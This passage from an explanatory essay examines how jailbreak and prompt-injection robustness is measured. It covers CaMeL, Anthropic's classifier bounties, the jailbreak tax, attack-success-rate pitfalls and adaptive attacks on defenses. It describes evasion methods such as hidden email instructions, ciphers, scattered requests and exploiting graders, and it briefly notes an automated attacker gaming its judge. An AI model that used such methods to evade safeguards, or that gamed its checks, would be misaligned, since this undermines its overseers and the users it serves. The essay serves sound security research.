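2. A second model reads the email and extracts the name and the address. It has no tools and can only hand back the values that the program needs.
3. A conventional piece of software runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
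4. Before each action, the same software checks the labels against rules that somebody has written in advance.

A hidden line could still cause the second model to extract the wrong address, which would send the price list to the attacker without changing the plan. The labels record that the address came from an email and not from the owner, so a suitable rule will block the message or ask the owner to confirm it.

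CaMeL makes an assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated assistant tasks, an assistant with CaMeL's guarantee in force completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended one. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. CaMeL doesn't suit tasks that the assistant can't plan without first reading the untrusted text. Willison finds the design promising but points out that it is for developers and doesn't help end users.

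The guarantee covers what the assistant does with its tools and where data goes, but not whether what it writes is true. If a customer asks for a summary of the cookbook's reviews, the hidden line can still make the second model recommend the rival. Information can also leak indirectly, such as through the number of times a program visits a web page. Someone also has to write good rules. If the rules are too loose, attacks get through, and if they are too strict, the owner has to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests.

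That last problem may be serious. In a study that Anthropic published when it made auto mode the default, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since auto mode replaces such approvals. A design that falls back on human consent can keep its formal guarantee even when its users approve the attack.

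Still, we can use the any-bypass standard to judge whether CaMeL works. Its guarantee is false if an email makes the assistant take a step that the owner's request didn't call for, though a misleading summary doesn't refute it. Developers can also fix rules of this kind, much as Willison fixes a faulty SQL query. Anthropic lets Claude's chat assistant open only certain web addresses, so that an injection can't make it send private data to an address of the attacker's choosing. In 2026 Ayush Paul found that the rule was too permissive and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed that particular hole by withdrawing the permission that had allowed it.

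### A standard that every model fails

The main objection to the any-bypass standard is that every deployed model fails it, so it can't separate good models from bad ones. On a test that Schneier quotes, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Calling all three broken doesn't help a company choose between them. The standard also can't be used to measure progress, since both of the models AISI tested count as broken even though the later one took testers far longer to bypass.

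Schulhoff, who ran an early public competition in prompt injection, argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that someone can break any current model or filter, because "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". But he thinks this seldom matters. A chatbot that only answers questions about a company can't do much damage, however badly it behaves. An assistant that reads incoming email and can also forward it could do more, because one hidden instruction could make it send its owner's messages to a thief.

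Whoever builds that assistant has to decide whether the model's own resistance can be the only protection between a stranger's email and the owner's inbox. A single realistic bypass is a good reason to say no, and lowering the attack success rate from 20% to 2% doesn't change the answer if one leak would be intolerable. Willison reasons this way about a public challenge in which people sent an AI assistant about 6,000 emails to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. He was impressed, but he still wouldn't rely on a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts offer "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker.

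Companies let employees read strangers' email and forward messages, even though con artists can fool them and no human clerk would pass the any-bypass test. But a con artist can't rehearse on a copy of the clerk, and a story that fools one clerk won't necessarily fool thousands of others the same morning. Unlimited search for attacks, and unlimited reuse of them, are much more plausible against a model that millions of people use than against a person.

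## How much a bypass must unlock

Suppose two customers jailbreak the bookshop's chatbot. One finds a trick that makes it reveal the ending of only one novel, while the other's trick works on nearly every novel in the shop. The any-bypass standard treats the two tricks the same because both are bypasses, but the owner would probably care a great deal about the difference.

A *narrow jailbreak* works on one forbidden request or a few. A *universal jailbreak* is one method that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a domain, such as the endings of mystery novels or chemical weapons. Even a universal jailbreak may do no harm. For example, the chatbot may name the wrong murderer, or the novel's ending may already be on Wikipedia. Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

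Testers count different things. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, counts each harmful request separately, whereas FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate is for a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreak severity in mid-2026, it noted that there was no agreed scale yet. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the draft as a scoring model to help companies and governments discuss the risks.

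### The case for the universal standard

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic tests mainly against universal jailbreaks. The concern is people without scientific training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person needs help with many separate steps, so one good answer helps very little. The answers must also be reliable, because the person can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and detailed, because general knowledge isn't enough to carry out a technical procedure. A universal jailbreak, which the paper defines as one that reliably gets detailed answers to the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, in effect gives that person a model with no safeguards.

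A simple calculation in the paper shows how much the number of steps matters. The attacker has to complete every step. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the model gives a full answer, and 50% of the time if the answer is half as detailed. An unguarded model always answers in full. A guarded one does so 60% of the time and gives half the detail otherwise, so each step has a 77% chance of success. The chance of completing the whole process is then:

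| Steps | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% |

For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at about five orders of magnitude, slightly more than these averages give. They offer this as an illustration and not an estimate, since real steps differ in difficulty and someone who goes wrong can often ask again. The argument is also weaker for skilled attackers. Someone who needs help with only one of the 50 steps is in the top row of the table, where the safeguards make little difference.

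### The bug bounty

The defense Anthropic tested consisted of two filters, one for inputs and one for outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples that a model wrote from a list of rules (the "constitution") about what to allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for the public, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

For two months, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part, which meant sending at least 15 queries and running into the filters at least three times. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

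That result depends on how Anthropic graded the answers. It had a version of Claude without safeguards answer each question, and used a model to turn those answers into a list of key points. Another model then counted how many of the points an attacker's answer contained. An answer passed if it contained at least half as many as the average unguarded answer. If the bookshop's owner graded endings this way, and an unguarded chatbot typically gave ten of the listed facts, a customer would need to extract five.

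Participants submitted 113 reports, and an answer passed if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none had passing answers to all ten. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six only by combining reports. Several people therefore found a universal jailbreak if "universal" means most of the questions in half the detail, but nobody did if it means all ten in half the detail or most of them in full detail.

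Even the passing answers may have been less useful than their scores suggest. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that touched on many of the listed points. (Judges make other mistakes too, which matter for any success rate.)

The defense also had an unfair advantage because the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and a chatbot that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. Anthropic had put robustness ahead of usefulness for this test and couldn't have sold the prototype as a product.

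The apparent universal jailbreak in one report relied on a programming error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifiers, which had worked correctly. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker who wanted the answers wouldn't have cared which part of the system had failed.

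### Ten thousand artificial attacks

Anthropic then built a more practical version of the filters, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with about 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts. Against a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed for its answers by 23.7%.

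This claim is about a success rate, which doesn't show whether any jailbreak was universal. A 4.4% success rate means that about 440 attacks still worked. They could all have used one technique that worked on every question, or they could have been unrelated flukes. No single technique got answers to all ten questions in this test. The test also set a lower bar for each answer than the bounty did. An answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, including at least two harmful ones.

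### The public demo

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it, but Anthropic bases its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four participants passed all eight levels, all on the sixth and seventh days.

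Anthropic decided that only one of the four participants had used a universal jailbreak. It called a second participant's jailbreak "borderline-universal" because the participant had to feed the model parts of the answer to get past the last question and change the method significantly for some of the others. The other two also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's criteria. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

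The reason for treating the borderline case differently is clearest when the attacker is a beginner. Someone who has to supply part of the answer must already know that part, so the model gives them less help than it seems to. Having to adapt the method is a smaller problem, since it mostly means the attacker needs more skill and time. But all four participants ended the week with passing answers to the same eight questions. The extra value of a universal method is that it will probably work on new questions too.

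The demo was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. But participants had only seven days, a limit a real attacker would not have faced.

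### The next generation

Anthropic kept attacking its own design and had a replacement by January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could beat the original filters by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer. A filter that sees only one side of the conversation can miss both attacks, so the new design reads the question and answer together. To save money, it screens every conversation with a very cheap check on the model's internal activity and passes suspicious ones to a more expensive filter.

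The paper also introduces a grade between narrow and universal. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model as the pass mark again. Paid testers attacked four versions:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
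| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four attacks that fully defeated the original design took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own reckoning. The final version withstood about 1,700 hours of testing, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic. It therefore did at least as well as the prototype of the first bounty without blocking nearly half of everything. (Anthropic, in its summary of the new system, recalls that one universal jailbreak turned up in a "bug bounty program" for the first generation. That seems to mean the public demo, because the two-month bounty produced none.)

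The counts in the last two columns are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. The testers also faced different questions and underlying models. The evidence that the final version is stronger than the original is suggestive, but there is very little evidence that it's stronger than the two versions in between.

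Reports of zero universal jailbreaks also need careful reading. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version let attackers get answers to at least six of the eight questions. The paper's definition of a universal jailbreak requires only "a majority of target queries", so this attack might well qualify. Anthropic could report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak because the test required all eight answers.

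In any case, the claim held only until May 2026, when Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that an automated universal attack got between 92% and 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, depending on the model.

### Willison's objection

Some critics thought Anthropic's first bounty set the wrong goal. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, was disappointed that it required a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the ten questions would still have shown "concerning gaps" in the protection.

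Anthropic did record those gaps. It paid participants according to how many questions they had answered, and the paper gives the distribution. But the headline result, "no universal jailbreak", leaves them out, so a reader who saw only that would not know that nine reports had passing answers to more than six questions. The later category of high-risk vulnerabilities partly provides what Willison wanted.

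How much a partial jailbreak matters depends on which answers the attacker lacks. Attackers got an answer to the hardest of the ten questions in only four reports, and to the easiest in more than 30. The calculation with 50 steps ignores this difference because it gives every step the same chance of success. A trained chemist who is missing one piece of information needs only a narrow jailbreak if that piece is among the easy ones. The case for the universal standard is much stronger for a beginner who needs everything, though two participants in the demo got all eight answers without a method that Anthropic considered universal.

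Willison also pasted the demo's first question, about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent, into the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model confidently answered, and added a disclaimer. This complicates both positions. Anyone who had jailbroken Claude to get that answer had bypassed Anthropic's defense, but the bypass probably provided little uplift, because they could have got something similar from a competitor just by asking. Counting forbidden answers can't measure uplift, however many questions are on the list. Testers would have to compare what the attacker gets from the jailbreak with what they could get from search engines, textbooks and other models.

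The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks has since become politically important. In June 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Mythos model. The company described a jailbreak of Fable 5 that month as narrow and non-universal, but its severity was still disputed, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank.

### The jailbreak tax

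A jailbroken model may answer every question and still be of little use, because its answers are worse. Many jailbreaks encode a request or hide it in a long story. The model then has to interpret the request while it works out the answer, and it makes more mistakes.

Researchers can't easily measure this on dangerous questions, because judging whether bomb instructions are any good takes an expert, and there is often no unguarded model to compare with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained open-weight Llama models to refuse questions about math or biology, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were right. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school math problems to be about bombs and other alarming things, so that the model's safety training would make it refuse.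 They also reworded the problems to be about harmless oddities such as unicorns, and kept only those that Claude could solve in that form. This made it unlikely that the strange wording caused any errors.

The *jailbreak tax* is the share of a model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak

Accuracy with the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. If a model's accuracy is normally 90% and falls to 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

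Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks. Some barely reduced the model's accuracy, while one that used another model to rewrite the request reduced accuracy in math by as much as 92%. Jailbreaks that got answers about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a tester who counted every answer as a success would have rated them about the same, even though one produced mostly wrong answers.

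The tax was still large for some attacks on stronger models. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the attacks that got past the original filters on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it's jailbroken, now looks unreliable as an extra layer of defense. In 2025 there was some reason to count on it, because Nikolić and colleagues had found that the tax was no lower for more capable models. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in 2026, when they ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using five sets of biology and other science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards,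 not from academic papers. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The automated attack that evaded the deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

Much of the difference seems to come from ciphers. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used one, and the weaker models often failed to decode the question. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker would lose more performance by using the weaker model than by jailbreaking the stronger one.

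The tax hasn't disappeared everywhere. It was higher on questions that required reasoning than on those that mostly required recall, averaging 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of biosecurity questions. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, several jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. That could matter because real misuse is likely to involve long tasks more often than multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, on harmless questions, and most of their jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current filters. They also reported results for the best of ten phrasings of each question, which an attacker without an answer key would have trouble identifying. The newest model they tested was Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 5 and Fable 5. They expect later models to lose even less.

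They conclude that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That seems right as a default, but a small loss of capability on each answer can add up. In the calculation with 50 steps, cutting each step's chance of success by 7.7% divides the whole process's chance of success by about 55, if any mistake makes the process fail. A 2% cut divides it by less than three. A developer who wants to count this loss in a safety case would have to measure it for the particular model, attack and task, and an attacker could invalidate the measurement by finding a jailbreak that reduces capability less.

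## What an attack success rate measures

The 4.4% that Anthropic reported for its filters, down from 86% without them, is an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of an attacker's goals that a judge counts as achieved within a stated number of tries. Researchers routinely use it to compare models, defenses and attacks. But before measuring it, a tester has to choose which goals to pursue, who or what does the attacking, how many tries each goal gets, and how to judge success.

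Suppose a tester tries five tricks on each of ten novels in the bookshop, and the chatbot reveals an ending in 12 of the 50 attempts. Those successes cover seven of the novels, and the best single trick works on four. The tester could correctly report 24% of attempts, 70% of novels using any of the tricks, or 40% of novels using only the best one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published rates differ in the same way, often without the papers stating it. Two well-known papers both report a "Top-1" rate, but one uses the method that gives 70% here and the other uses the one that gives 40%.

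The measure comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers there report accuracy under attack, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one slightly. Most of the four choices were easy for image classifiers. The goal was any wrong label, the judge only had to compare two labels, and the attacker could change the pixels only up to a fixed limit. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms needing little computation also attacked these classifiers far more effectively than any person could. Researchers lost most of these advantages when they turned to language models. The goals became open-ended, somebody had to decide whether an answer was really harmful, and in 2025 skilled people still routinely outperformed automated attacks.

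### Even and uneven risk

The number of tries has the most predictable effect. If each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, 100 tries give 63%. It's tempting to apply this to any defense with a one-try rate of 1%, but that rate is an average over goals, and very different defenses can share it:

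| Tries per goal | Every goal has a 1% chance per try | A tenth of the goals have a 10% chance, the rest none | One goal in 100 always succeeds, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

A patient attacker will eventually get almost anything past the first defense. The last defense fails immediately on one novel but protects all the others, however long the attacker persists. The bookshop's owner would probably prefer the last defense, unless the unprotected novel is the one everybody wants to ask about.

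For a given one-try success rate, differences in risk between goals can only lower the success rate over K tries. The K-try rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over all the goals, and raising a goal's p adds less to that average the higher p already is. Using the one-try rate as p in the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the K-try rate, provided that the attacker doesn't learn from failed tries.

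Real models fall between the extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If every try had the same 4.7% chance of success, whatever the goal, the later figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The estimate for ten tries is fairly close, but the one for 100 is much too high because the attacks failed on more than a third of the goals even after 100 tries.

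Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives success rates by number of attempts for several settings, two of which VentureBeat highlighted. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The same model's rate therefore ranged from zero to 78.6%, depending on the setting and the number of attempts.

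### One sample against 392

Comparing success rates can mislead readers who don't know how many tries each method got. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that introduced a new jailbreak for Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, and reported a success rate of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for an older one. The new method had the model answer each request 392 times, eight times under each of 49 settings, most of which varied how randomly the model chose its words. The method succeeded if the most promising answer passed the judge. The older method got one answer per request.

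A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Enrolling more patients wouldn't fix that problem. A fairer test would have let the older method choose from 392 of the 500 versions of each prompt it had produced along the way.

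They then reran part of the experiment, with 49 answers to each request under every setting. For a single answer, the success rate stayed around 0.2 except when the model chose its words very randomly. For the best of 49, it rose steadily as randomness increased. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but gave others a small chance where they had practically none before. This spread the risk more evenly across requests with little change in the average, so more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

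A second comparison had a similar flaw. Its researchers had tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 tries per request, against a baseline in which the plain request got only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries on Llama 2 7B, at a very random setting, and 0.83 of them succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others less than 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. But they do suggest that much of what looked like clever jailbreaking was just asking again. (Llama 2 dates from 2023, and plain repetition may achieve much less against a current model.)

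### Harmless goals and mistaken judges

Another problem with that second study was that many of its 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, and the study reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared those ten requests with the policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. A model that answers such requests may be following its developer's rules.

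Judges can also distort a rate. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the measured rate is then

t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems that get different scores from the same judge. Their figures imply these error rates:

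| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successes the judge recognizes | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse only because the judge scores its answers differently. The judge's accuracy is 80% on both systems, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the problem. Similar errors occur in practice. In one published evaluation, a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude 3 Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look much less safe than Sonnet.

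False positives matter most when the true rate is low, as it increasingly is. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its refusals as successes. The measured rate is 1% for one try. With 100 tries per goal, it rises to 63% if the judge's errors are independent, the same rate as for a model with a real 1% chance of complying on each try. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* judged every apparent success a second time, which removes false positives but does not recover successes that the first judge missed.

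Automated attackers can make a judge's errors worse because they search for whatever scores well. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase. The repetition made the target more likely to echo the phrase, but a high score earned this way was little evidence of whether the defense worked.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

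A defense's attack success rate can range from near zero to almost 100% depending on the attacker. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations published adaptive attacks on 12 defenses. Most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

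The attacks all work by trial and error: propose an input, score the result, keep what looks promising, and revise it. A language model did the proposing in most of the automated attacks, and in some of them its developers also trained it on the results as it went. The defenses fall into four groups:

| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or formatting in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
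| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON, over 80% for Data Sentinel |

MELON also gives a rough measure of how much secrecy helps a defense. It runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had the full design succeeded 95% of the time.

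These rates depend on the model behind the defense. Most come from tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama models. With GPT-5 Mini, the same automated search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard. The static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, yet the search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. A developer who tested a useless defense on GPT-5 Mini with only the static attacks could therefore have truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

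PIGuard, the filter that held up best, also made the assistant much less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by attack success rate, because they tested most of them in the setting used in each defense's own paper.

They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat all 40 challenges, each of which had its own model, task and, in many cases, defense. Both the contestants and the automated search attempted 29 scenarios. The contestants together succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario. The most successful person who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

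But most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, for example, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any of the models. Someone could quote that figure to praise the defenses or the 100% to condemn them. The lower figure describes a typical submission, and many submissions came from beginners. Success rates per submission also vary in ways that are hard to take at face value. On one Gemini model, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and only 29% without it. The higher figure treats hundreds of people as a single attacker who needs to succeed only once, which is closer to how attacks spread in practice.

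The higher figure also fits the aim of Nasr and colleagues, which was to find out whether the defenses work at all. It is less useful to a company that expects only casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues say that Meta SecAlign provides "essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries", but it stops nearly all of the static attacks, which some real attackers will just copy from the internet. They also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

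### Replies and later defenses

*Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents a Llama model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. A revised version of the paper cites Nasr and colleagues and concedes that the model, like all existing defenses, is "still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". The paper still claims that the model is more secure than several commercial models. That comparison is based on static tests, so both statements can be true.

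Chen and colleagues' own tests had already suggested the same thing. On a standard set of simulated assistant tasks, static attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. In a simpler test, where the attacker only had to make the model print a particular word, a white-box attack succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model. Chen and colleagues call that attacker unrealistically strong because it needs the model's parameters. But they published the parameters themselves, and the search that Nasr and colleagues used to reach 96% didn't need them.

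Chen and colleagues also show that a static test can hide a real difference between defenses. They trained one version of the model on answers from an old OpenAI model and another on answers from the undefended Llama model itself. Static attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against the first and 0.5% against the second. Under a basic adaptive attack, the rates were 44.7% and 0.5%. Yet the white-box attack succeeded against the second version nearly half the time, so a test can be adaptive and still use a weak attack.

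Other researchers have since repeated the exercise with different attackers. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defense, DRIFT, and designed attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on several types of defense, and the adaptive ones did better against every type. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) extends the method to agents that browse the web. Its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know about the defense and shows every agent the same pop-up, while its adaptive attacker refines the pop-up separately for each defense.

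At least one later defense, which relies on ordinary code, has done much better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks by a program that tried to extract secrets the model had been told to keep. The attacker learned from the defender's replies over hundreds of rounds, and every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one configuration that didn't leak, in 15,000 attacks, used a conventional program to check each reply before the user saw it. If those attacks had been independent, that attacker's true success rate would probably be below 0.02%. The task suits such a filter, though, because the filter can look for particular secrets, and it would have more trouble recognizing bad advice about cookbooks.

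It is less clear how well designs that check an agent's actions against fixed rules would do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of such designs, including CaMeL and the open-source Progent, by an attacker who knows the rules. The paper states in advance that near-zero attack success under a strong attack would be evidence that these defenses are better than the older ones, and that a collapse would mean the field was repeating its mistake. Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL and similar designs out of their own tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected.

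### Stronger attackers, higher rates

By late 2026, the static attacks had stopped working on leading models, and so had most of the first adaptive ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers had therefore solved prompt injection. They built a new attacker from 16 AI agents, which worked in pairs, shared notes, and had 320 tries in total for each goal.

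The attacker's goals are unusual. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, the attacker has to make an assistant take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading when the user asked to book a chemistry tutor. If the goal were malicious, a model might refuse simply because it recognized the harm, and the refusal would be wrongly counted as resistance to the injection. Ordinary code checks whether the assistant's action matches the one the attacker intended, which avoids most of the problems with using a model as the judge.

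Kurakin and colleagues then varied the model that did the attacking. They switched off Google's outer defenses, so these are rates for the models alone, within 150 tries:

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

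A tester who had only the weaker attackers would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack. When Argon itself was the attacker and used all 320 tries, the attack success rate was 34%.

That last increase is larger than retries alone would explain. Attackers broke 13 of the 100 scenarios in the first 150 tries. At the same rate, they would have broken about 13 of the remaining 87 in the next 170 tries, or fewer if some scenarios were harder to break than others. They actually broke 21. Chance could account for some of the difference, but the attackers were also reading each other's notes and concentrating on whatever seemed to work. The retry formula gives an upper limit only for attackers who, unlike adaptive ones, don't learn as they go.

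Within each column of the table, the goals, attacker, number of tries and judge are the same, so the models' rates can be compared. Argon is the most resistant of the three whichever model attacks. Rates can also be compared within the 15-attempt test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which Opus 5's rate was 2.0%. The Decoder reports that the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5%, which is good evidence that Opus 5 resists that kind of attack better.

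Comparing rates from different papers is much harder. Kurakin and colleagues couldn't rerun most earlier adaptive attacks, because researchers often keep their code and attacking models private to prevent misuse. The one open-source attack they could run succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer defenses on. Their own method, using a different attacking model from the ones in the table, succeeded in 6. The table shows rates of 83% or more for the same model without those defenses, but the goals and the number of tries also differed, so we can't attribute the gap to the defenses alone.

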